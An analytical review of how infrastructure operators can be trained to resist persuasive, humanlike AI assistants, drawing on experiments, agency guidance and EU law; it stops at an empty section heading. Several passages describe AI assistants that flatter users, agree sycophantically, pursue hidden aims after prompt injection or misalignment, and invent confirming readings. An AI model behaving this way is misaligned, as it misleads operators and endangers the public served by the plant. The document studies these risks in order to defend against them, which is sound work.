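# Training infrastructure operators to resist persuasive and humanlike AI: protocols and evidence

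## Operators, AI assistants and the idea of a cognitive firewall

Power grids, water works, railways and pipelines depend on operators, people who monitor and control a physical process, usually from a control room. They work through sensors, controllers and software called operational technology (OT). Over the past two years, vendors and utilities have begun to give operators AI assistants. These assistants answer questions in plain language, recommend a course of action and sometimes give arguments for it. Some are also agentic, meaning they can carry out steps by themselves.

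There is a small, scattered literature on how operators can keep their own judgment when working with an AI assistant that is fluent, friendly and occasionally wrong. Some writers use "cognitive firewall" as a loose term for training and routines meant to ensure that people independently judge an AI's output before acting on it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of online volunteers, students, clinicians and older kinds of automation, so its usefulness for infrastructure operators largely depends on how well it applies to control rooms.

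### What an operator does

Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities, described the grid operator's job at a 2026 engineering panel, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The operator makes sense of alarms, trends, weather and prices, uses forecasts and simulations to help decide what to do, and then acts by switching equipment, dispatching generators or filing a report.

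Alarms are hard to make sense of when there are so many. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, gives the rate in an alarm flood as 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can weigh alarms at that rate, so a person or a system has to pick out the ones that matter. Much of the AI now offered to control rooms does this job.

Operators' work is also changing for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Signe Svensson's 2025 thesis *Being in Control*, based on interviews and questionnaires, describes a power system so volatile that operators now spend less time watching and more time acting. Automation may make the job passive again, which becomes a problem when the automation fails.

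There is little evidence on operators' own views. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports questionnaire responses from 15 Nordic grid operators. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would demand. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems had added to their hesitation. The sample is too small and regional to represent the profession, and the findings concern automation in general, not conversational assistants. Still, they give some reason to doubt the assumption that operators trust machines too readily. These operators were already wary, and a course that taught only suspicion could leave them worse off.

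### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe an industrial site as a stack of levels. Level 0 consists of the sensors, valves and motors, and level 1 of the local controllers that regulate them. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems and screens for a single process, and level 3 contains the systems that oversee the whole site and store its history. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

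CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, used this model in guidance on AI in OT, written with partners at home and in five other countries. The agencies place predictive models, which learn what normal measurements look like and flag deviations, mostly at levels 0 to 3. A controller may run a small one to spot anomalies, and a larger one may forecast when a pump will need maintenance. They place large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chat assistants, mostly at levels 4 and 5, where the LLMs may work on data that the plant has exported. They also say that owners almost certainly should not let an LLM make safety decisions in OT, because it can fabricate a plausible answer.

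Operators work at levels 2 and 3, so in the agencies' account the AI on their screens raises flags, while planners and office staff use conversational AI.

The separation was even sharper two years ago. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed reported uses of AI in energy, water and finance and found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. That same year, NREL (since renamed NLR) described its own work as the first research effort to apply LLMs to decisions in a grid control room.

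Conversational tools have since moved closer to the control room. California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, began piloting one in July 2025, when Smart Energy International published *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). By 2026 the system was in daily use, according to Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, which built it. Each night it takes under eight minutes to go through more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day, and staff can question it through a chatbot. These staff review outages but do not operate switches, so the assistant influences the control room indirectly, through their reviews.

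Other assistants are closer to the controls. Tidwell (2025), in *GenAI Comes to Infrastructure With Emerson's Ovation Advisor*, describes an assistant that Emerson has built into its control platform for power and water plants, for use by control-room staff and maintenance teams. The utility company Veolia has a system called "Talk to My Plant" that lets operators ask about a water plant and get recommendations. Stock, in *The Intelligent Ecosystem*, reports that it has been tested at twelve pilot sites and that Veolia eventually aims to have the system act autonomously under human supervision. EPRI (2026) offers control rooms a tool that takes plain-English questions about alarms.

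The AI that operators work with most directly may turn out to be less conversational. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water that place recommendations directly in the operator's control and alarm screens and act only with human approval. If a turbine start-up stalls, for instance, one of them identifies the cause and proposes a fix. Emerson contrasts these agents with "chatbot-style interfaces". Their recommendations lack a warm conversational tone, but they appear where operators are used to finding facts, which could still make them seem authoritative.

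Industry sources disagree about how far AI has moved into plant control. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* places the AI in a layer beside the control system, outside the control loop, the cycle in which a controller reads a sensor and adjusts the process. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the loop itself. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial sites, and Emerson sells assistants, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. They may also be describing different products. Still, the announcements establish that the agencies' "mostly levels 4 and 5" no longer covers every LLM an operator might meet.

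### A filter, a meter and a friendly assistant

In a hypothetical water plant, a sensor behind each filter measures turbidity, the cloudiness caused by suspended particles. One evening the reading after one filter starts to climb. The filter may be letting particles through, in which case the operator should take it out of service before cloudy water flows towards customers, or the sensor may be faulty and the water fine. The operator asks the plant's AI assistant, which has a first name and a warm manner. It replies that the sensor is faulty, mentions that the same one drifted in the spring, thanks the operator for staying on top of things and urges keeping the filter in service. The operator could take a sample by hand and test it, but that takes time and there are other alarms to deal with.

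Such a plant could buy the product today. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* offers the company's natural-language assistant for water and wastewater as well as power.

The first name, the warmth and the thanks are *humanlike* (or anthropomorphic) *cues*, features that make a system seem like a person. Other examples are a voice, "I" statements and expressions of feeling. The trade press presents these cues as a merit. Tidwell, for example, likens using Emerson's assistant to talking with an experienced coworker.

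*Persuasion* is an attempt to change what someone believes or does, by good reasons or bad. If an AI assistant urges an operator to discount a sensor because it has a history of drifting, that is a good reason, provided the history is true. *Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its aim or by exploiting weaknesses in how people judge. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that software has an intended function and human thought does not, so it is unclear what counts as exploiting a mind and what counts as legitimately persuading it. People who are being manipulated are often the last to notice. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that the main danger may come from traits that bypass people's normal vigilance, even without falsehood or intent. The same optimization that makes conversational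 AI useful could also give it these traits. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis, not a measured effect.

*Sycophancy* is a system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. If the operator had asked whether that sensor was malfunctioning again, a sycophantic assistant would have agreed, whatever the readings showed. The same system can also pressure the user. In an article from MIT Sloan, Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick says that systems like GPT-4, now an old model, affirm the user first, then escalate their persuasion when the user challenges them.

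Other terms describe what the operator does. *Over-reliance* means accepting the assistant's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* is an older and broader term than over-reliance. It covers both following wrong advice from a machine and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of the second error, noting that staff who lean on AI may overlook safety-critical information that the AI has also overlooked. *Complacency* is the habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies, which can go on for months before an error reveals it.

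*Discernment* is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from trusting all advice less. Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an operator accepts them all. The operator makes 10 mistakes, all from over-reliance. If a stern warning then leads the operator to reject one recommendation in five, with no better idea of which are wrong, the operator will on average reject 2 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. Cases of over-reliance fall from 10 to 8, which would look like success in a study that counted nothing else, but total mistakes rise from 10 to 26 and discernment has not improved. Under-reliance may do less harm than over-reliance. Taking a healthy filter out of service is usually less serious than sending cloudy water to a town, so a plant might reasonably accept several false alarms to avoid one real failure, but it should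 know that it is making that trade-off.

### Four situations that call for different defences

Suppose the assistant's claim about the sensor is false. What would have protected the operator depends on why it is false.

An AI assistant's wrong answer may be an error that no one intended. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who spoke on the panel that Khuhro describes, warned that LLMs output data classes that do not exist and that poor or outdated data can lead to invalid answers. The operator can expose such an error by drawing a sample by hand, the sort of cross-check the agencies want staff to learn. An operator who knows where the assistant tends to fail will have a fair idea of when to check.

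With a flattering assistant, the error starts with what the operator already believes. An operator who suspects a faulty sensor reveals that suspicion in the question, the assistant agrees, and the operator mistakes the agreement for an independent opinion. A list of the assistant's usual weak spots is little help, because the error depends on the beliefs of the person asking. It would be better to ask without revealing a view, or to check the other instruments first.

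An assistant may also pursue an aim that it conceals. An attacker can cause this, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the assistant will read. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, and warn that attackers may manipulate AI to bypass safety measures. The assistant may instead be misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals its developers did not intend. In both cases, the assistant may send a false message just when the operator is least able to check it, and support it with invented confirmation. A year of good advice beforehand is weak evidence that the message is true. Asking the same assistant to fetch a second sensor's reading does not check the message, because the assistant could invent that reading too. The hand-drawn sample still works as a check if the result reaches the operator without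 passing through the assistant.

The message may instead come from an outsider who uses AI to write or speak as the shift supervisor and tells the operator to leave the filter alone. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) describes how attackers pose as an authority, pretend to belong to the target's own group, and make themselves likeable with polite and familiar language. Lessons on how LLMs fail don't address this attack, because the technical content of the message may be correct. The operator needs to call the supervisor back on a known number.

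Huang and Zhu distinguish "cognitive security", which concerns deliberate exploitation of human weaknesses, from "cognitive reliability". Honest error and flattery are reliability problems, while a hijacked assistant or an impostor is a security problem. Misalignment does not fit either category very well, because it involves concealment but no attacker.

Checking with an independent source is useful in all four situations, but depending on the situation, what must be independent is the measurement, the operator's own first opinion, the channel that carries the reading, or the identity of the caller. Training for one situation may therefore not help with another. For example, an operator who learns to catch fabricated readings may be no better at catching a cloned voice. This is an inference from how the situations differ. Measuring how much skill carries over would require an experiment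 that trains people on one situation and tests them on another.

### Where the phrase comes from

A network firewall lets authorised traffic through and blocks the rest. Employees have been compared to firewalls since at least 1 October 2001, when a group of government, industry and nonprofit bodies launched a campaign called Human Firewall. Caterinicchia (2001), in *Human Firewall launches campaign*, lists an FBI programme coordinator and an Ernst & Young partner among the charter members of the campaign's council. The security consultant Charles Wood, who wrote a manifesto for visitors to the campaign's website to sign, argued that the prevailing emphasis on technological solutions was not working and that the remedy was awareness. An undated passage from Cisco Press describes the good employee as someone who filters practices much as a firewall filters traffic.

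Conversational AI revived the firewall metaphor. Aydin (2025) presents a training protocol in *Think First, Verify Always* and calls people "Firewall Zero", the first line of defence against AI-enabled threats. Aydin also describes human judgment as a cognitive firewall between an algorithm's suggestion and a person's action. Beg (2026), in *The human firewall*, extends the older phrase to whole organizations and adds a computational model for detecting drift in people's behaviour, which Beg presents as illustrative and not validated.

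Other writers use "cognitive firewall" to mean software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), cognitive firewalls are technical tools that could help users notice manipulation. Two later papers are about protecting AI systems and don't involve training people. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) covers AI agents that browse the web, and *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which appeared a few months later, covers guarding a language model while it runs.

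There is no agreed standard for a cognitive firewall. A utility that asks its suppliers for one might get a short course for its operators or a filter on a model's output, and it cannot tell from the name which of the four situations it has paid to guard against.

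## Identifying which cues change an operator's decision

Before a plant trains operators to resist its AI assistant, it needs to know which of the assistant's features change their decisions. The assistant at the hypothetical water plant has a first name, a warm manner, a confident diagnosis and a habit of agreeing. If only the habit of agreeing has much effect, a course that gives all four features equal time will devote most of that time to features that matter little.

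A feature can do harm by changing how people judge the advice or by making the advice worse. Experiments on people's judgment often measure trust, which is a weak proxy for decisions because someone can like an assistant and still ignore its advice. This section gives more weight to results when the researchers also recorded what people chose. None of the experiments involved infrastructure operators.

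### Warmth

Psychologists commonly hold that people judge each other on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do the job). In theory, users check a warm assistant less because it seems well-meaning.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) is the test closest to a control room. It asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for a fictional flood barrier that adjusts itself using sensors. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated, and decided again. All four versions of the assistant gave the same counterarguments. One added greetings, praise and emojis, another explained things through the participant's job, studies or hobbies,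 a third did both and a fourth did neither.

The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller, but the version with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. Decisions hardly differed between versions. After the conversation, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

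An assistant can apparently persuade people to side with it over experts without any charm. The experiment is less conclusive about warmth itself, because each version had only about 100 participants and a modest effect on decisions could have been missed. Participants also rated the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment really compared a fairly friendly assistant with a very friendly one. Emojis may have looked unprofessional, as Yazan and colleagues suggest but did not test. Because the scenario had no right answer, the study measured influence, not whether anyone's judgment got worse.

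There is better evidence that warmth can make the advice worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) five language models on some 3,700 chatbot replies. Another model had rewritten these replies to sound warmer, and had been instructed to keep the content the same. The researchers then asked both the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

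The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The paper's headline figure is an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. The top of the headline range must therefore describe particular models and conditions.

Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. With one exception among the smaller models, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would probably not notice the problem.

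How much of this carries over to a plant depends on how the vendor made its assistant friendly. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the effect was smaller and less consistent, though two of the models still lost up to 12 and 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. The models date from 2024, and none of the questions concerned industrial equipment. The gap between warm and original models widened most when users expressed sadness, which operators seldom do with an alarm assistant. The gap was 7.4 points when users mentioned how much was at stake, as operators might well do. There is still a clear risk for the water plant, because an operator who reports suspecting a faulty sensor may be wrong, and the assistant's friendly manner may have made it more likely to agree.

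### A name, a face and a humanlike manner

Warmth is one of several humanlike cues. People may respond to the others with habits learned from dealing with people, and so credit the system with more competence and goodwill than it has.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, varied these cues. In their main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a version of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone, uneven response times and an empathetic manner that included follow-up questions. The most machine-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to facts.

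Participants rated the humanlike version about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale, but not more competent or intelligent. It also did not generally raise trust, measured either by questions or by a game in which trusting the chatbot could cost participants money. Design choices that raised trust in some countries could lower it in others. The result is close to null, and the sample was much larger and more varied than most. The study's main limitation here is that participants chatted about harmless topics and had no advice to accept or refuse. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which sells chatbots.

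Results in a financial setting are more mixed. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people online an investment adviser with different humanlike designs. People who saw the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more and, through that trust, saw less risk in following it. Overall, seeing the adviser as humanlike was associated with lower perceived risk among participants who knew little about finance, but with higher perceived risk among those who knew a lot.

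Operators know their plants well, so they may react more like the second group and become warier when an assistant acts like a colleague. This is a guess, partly because the analysis by Reani and colleagues relies on how humanlike each person found the adviser, which the researchers could not assign at random. People inclined to trust the adviser may also have been inclined to see it as human. The researchers also measured feelings of risk rather than investments.

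A plant therefore loses little by removing the assistant's name and avatar, but it is unlikely to gain much protection. In an earlier study of 1,100 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot feel human or not. Participants mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. Flow, understanding and speed are much harder to remove because they also make the assistant useful.

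### Confident tone and personal detail

People who cannot check a claim may take the speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The hypothetical assistant tells the operator flatly that the sensor is faulty, without mentioning that the filter might be failing. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI search engine's first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both trust in the system and agreement with its answers, but they do not give the size of the effect. Lower agreement would help an operator only if the assistant sounded unsure more often when it was wrong. If it hedged every answer, operators might reject more good advice as well as bad.

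Personalisation is supposed to make a message feel familiar and relevant, so that people pay attention and become less wary. Tailoring the explanations did not help the flood-barrier assistant, and the research on political persuasion that Yazan and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, GPT-4 out-argued humans when it was given some information about its opponents. In another, with 77,000 participants, personalisation made no difference. A third team analysed three experiments and concluded that personalisation was the most effective strategy, then ran a fourth with an unpersonalised control group and found no significant difference.

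If every participant gets a personalised message and many change their minds, researchers may attribute the change to personalisation when it was due to the arguments.

What the assistant personalises probably matters too. The flood-barrier assistant personalised only the framing, for instance by using analogies from a participant's line of work. Yazan and colleagues mention another study in which matching the content of explanations to the criteria people already used for their decisions raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. In a control room, an assistant that has learned which arguments the operator tends to accept may therefore be a greater concern than one that knows the operator's job title.

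### Agreement

An assistant can mislead by agreeing even if everything it says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why with a simple model. Suppose someone is weighing several hypotheses, *h*, and receives a piece of evidence, *d*. A rational person updates by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*)

A hypothesis gains support to the extent that it made the evidence likely. If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, repeated updating moves a person towards the truth. But if the person first tells an assistant their favourite hypothesis, *h\**, the assistant may pick evidence that would be typical if *h\** were true. The person then updates as if it were a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses people might state and the evidence they would then get, beliefs end up exactly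 where they began. Each person becomes more confident in the hypothesis they stated, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. This can happen to people who reason without bias, because they are mistaken about where the evidence came from.

In a version of the filter example with invented numbers, the operator thinks a faulty sensor and a failing filter are equally likely. An even-handed search of the plant's records would turn up a note about past sensor drift 60% of the time if the sensor is faulty and 30% of the time if the filter is failing. Finding such a note should raise the probability of a faulty sensor from 50% to 67%. But if the assistant searched for drift because the operator had mentioned it, and would have found a real note in either case, the probability should stay at 50%.

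Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
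|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, who became slightly more confident even though most were wrong. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on choosing sequences. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, so praise does not seem to have been the main problem.

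The gap in discovery between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large, though the comparison was unplanned. The confidence figures are a little less reliable because 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The puzzle was also abstract, and the answer had no consequences. An operator has instruments whose readings don't depend on the operator's theory, which should limit the damage as long as the operator checks them and doesn't rely on the assistant to choose which readings to show.

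Praise might make a chatbot's agreement easier to resist. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either came to agree with them or kept giving both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants found the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than when it stayed balanced (4.03), and one compared the flattering, agreeable version to a "yes man". When the tone was neutral, agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more.

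The effect was small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, and participants were not asked to make a decision. If the pattern holds, though, a course that taught operators to distrust flattery would prepare them for the version that people already find suspicious. Agreement from a dry, professional assistant is harder to notice, and industrial vendors are more likely to build that kind.

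### Hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical choices about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents and rated the options again. The first agent was meant to help. The second had secret instructions to steer people to a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

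For purchases, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to either manipulative agent. With the helpful agent, the rate was 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract, so the effect is large either way. For emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative agent and 13% with the helpful one.

The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, but it did make the agent easier to detect. Among people choosing purchases, 29% of those whose agent had the list brought up signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the secret instructions. More than three-quarters of participants still called each manipulative agent helpful. Learning to recognise manipulation tactics may therefore do little against an agent that pursues a hidden aim in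 an ordinary way, by emphasising some facts and playing down others.

These were hypothetical purchases with no product to inspect, while an operator can draw a sample from the filter. That is a reason to expect smaller effects in a plant, if the operator has time to take the sample and sees a reason to. Research on operators themselves has barely begun. NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, has described the aims and methods of a project on how attackers could use AI agents and virtual reality to manipulate infrastructure operators, but the description includes no findings.

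### A false report in a familiar format

In a recent military case, an AI error reportedly went uncaught until an operation was under way. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources, describes a report, circulated in the spring during the war with Iran, that wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

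According to Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the conclusion in the military's usual format for such reports. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but notes that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the AI to reach the conclusion. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

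The case is therefore good evidence that over-reliance can happen when the stakes are very high, but it provides no evidence about warmth, names or flattery. It does suggest that a familiar format, which the experiments leave out, can be a cue. Schuler writes that the report's format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product, and it may have had no conversational features by the time others read it. Recommendations placed directly in an operator's alarm screen, like those of Emerson's new agents, could also gain credibility from a familiar format.

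### Listing the cues and decisions at a water plant

There is no established method for working out which cues matter at a particular plant, but the experiments suggest a fairly short procedure.

It makes sense to begin with decisions, because a cue that affects no decision is harmless. The water plant would list the points in a shift where the assistant gives advice and an operator acts on it, and note the cost of being wrong in each direction. Someone would then read through the assistant's past answers on those decisions and mark the cues, including ones that don't look humanlike, such as speed, the absence of any hedge, or a format borrowed from the control system. The last column of the list names evidence that reaches the operator without passing through the assistant. Part of the result might look like this:

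| Decision | Cue to look for | If the advice is wrong | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter in service or take it out | Agreement with the operator's first guess, backed by selected records | Cloudy water flows towards customers, or a healthy filter sits idle | A sample drawn and tested by hand |
| Recalibrate the turbidity sensor | A flat diagnosis with no alternatives | A technician "corrects" a sensor that was right | A portable meter |
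| Dismiss an alarm or pass it on | A recommendation that looks like an ordinary alarm entry | A second fault goes unnoticed | The original alarm list and trends |
| Change the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes particles clump | A reminder of what this operator did last time | An old dose goes into water that has since changed | A jar test, which tries several doses on a small scale |

Next, the plant can test the assistant without involving any operators. It takes past events whose causes are now known and asks the assistant about each one three times: once neutrally, once with the remark that the sensor is probably faulty, and once with the remark that the filter is probably failing. If the assistant blames the sensor in 4 events out of 10 when asked neutrally, in 9 when the remark suggests the sensor and in 2 when it suggests the filter, its answer depends heavily on the remark,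 and agreement goes to the top of the list. Running the same events with the friendly persona switched on and off would show whether warmth makes the assistant less accurate, as it did in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

Only a trial with operators can show whether a cue changes what they do. Operators would see the same recommendations with and without the cue, and some recommendations would have to be wrong so that the trial could distinguish a cue that makes people gullible from one that makes them accept good advice. Most plants have too few operators to test everything this way, so reserving such trials for the most consequential decisions is reasonable. Until then, existing experiments justify giving agreement and one-sided evidence priority over names and avatars.

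A hidden aim will not appear in the cue column, because a competent manipulator's answers look like anyone else's. The plant's only protection is the evidence in the last column. If that column is empty for a decision, or lists a reading the operator normally gets by asking the assistant, the decision needs a new source of evidence before operators are trained on it.

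## Choosing a protocol: what has been proposed and what has been tested

A plant has to give operators a routine to follow once it knows which decisions its AI assistant can influence and what evidence could contradict the assistant. Several governments have issued relevant advice or laws, although most of these concern AI in general. Researchers and consultants have also proposed routines, and Aydin tested one, "Think First, Verify Always", in a randomised trial.

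### What the security agencies advise

The official advice most relevant to control rooms comes from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies. They worry that operators who rely on AI will lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that some will misread its output and act wrongly. They recommend that staff learn the fundamentals of AI and some threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could be attacked. They also want staff to check the AI against "alternative sensors", which include human senses as well as vibration sensors, temperature sensors and voltage readings. Staff should know what to do if the AI is wrong and stay competent at running the process themselves. Owners should write clear procedures that set out everyone's role in normal operation, interventions and incidents.

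This gives the hypothetical water plant a good start. A sample drawn by hand from behind the filter is an alternative sensor in the agencies' sense, and a written procedure could specify when to draw one. But the advice is voluntary and general. The agencies do not suggest how long a training course should last, how to tell whether it worked, or which outputs to check. Operators cannot check every output, and the assistant would not be worth using if they had to draw a sample to verify each answer.

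The agencies' firmest warning, that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, is also hard to apply. At the water plant, the operator formally makes the decision about the filter and the assistant only supplies a diagnosis, so the plant could say it complies. But if the operator accepts every diagnosis unchecked, the LLM is in effect making the decision. Whether the plant follows the advice then depends on the operator's habits, which a system diagram doesn't show.

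The guidance does not mention persuasion, flattery or humanlike cues. When the agencies write about manipulation, they mean attackers tampering with data, models or software. Two of their recommendations could make an operator easier to persuade. The first is that operators ask the AI to document how it reached its output. An LLM's reply is more text from the same source and may consist of arguments, and the flood-barrier experiment in the previous section suggests that arguments alone can turn people against expert advice. The agencies themselves say it is unclear whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT. The second recommendation is to keep people involved in decisions. This is sensible, but the agencies list "increased trust" as a benefit without saying that the trust should be deserved.

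The recommendations on testing are better on this point. Owners should know the conditions in which the AI fails and its ratio of false alarms to true ones. They should also ask vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to running without AI. Operators would find this information more useful than a general lecture on AI, because they would learn when their own assistant needs checking.

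### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules that affect operator training. One applies to almost every organisation that uses AI, and the other only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed both in July 2026.

The general rule, Article 4, used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, and states that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

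A plant can therefore meet Article 4 with almost any reasonable course. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law prescribes no format and requires no certificate. The regulator still recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. Its suggested syllabus covers the basics of data and AI, then the organisation's own systems and their risks, then training for particular roles. The syllabus does not include persuasion, but a plant could add it to the role-specific training.

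The rules for high-risk systems require more. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. That description fits an operator who follows a wrong recommendation better than one who misses a failing filter because the assistant's output never included it, since the second operator had no output to rely on. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

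Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and Article 14 does not cover how a system's tone or arguments might produce it. The Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those used in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules of their own, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

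The water plant's assistant may not fall under these rules. AI used in water supply is high-risk only if it is a *safety component*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises draft Commission guidelines that define this term narrowly. Under the draft, the system must directly protect the physical infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be officially designated a critical entity. An AI pressure sensor in a water network qualifies, but tools that only support, inform or optimise do not, nor does a predictive maintenance tool for a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently. Even a high-risk system is exempt if it was in use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

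The Omnibus itself leaves more room for argument. It excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could describe the assistant as a convenience for staff, and a critic could reply that a wrong diagnosis may send cloudy water to a town. The vendor's best answer would be that the operator would catch the error, but automation bias puts that in doubt. If regulators accept the answer, the exemption will depend on the operator's vigilance while removing the rules meant to protect it, and the plant will have only the mild duty in Article 4. The Commission was still consulting on its draft guidelines in June, before the Omnibus became law, so the final version may settle the matter differently.

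### Aviation's rule against treating AI as a person

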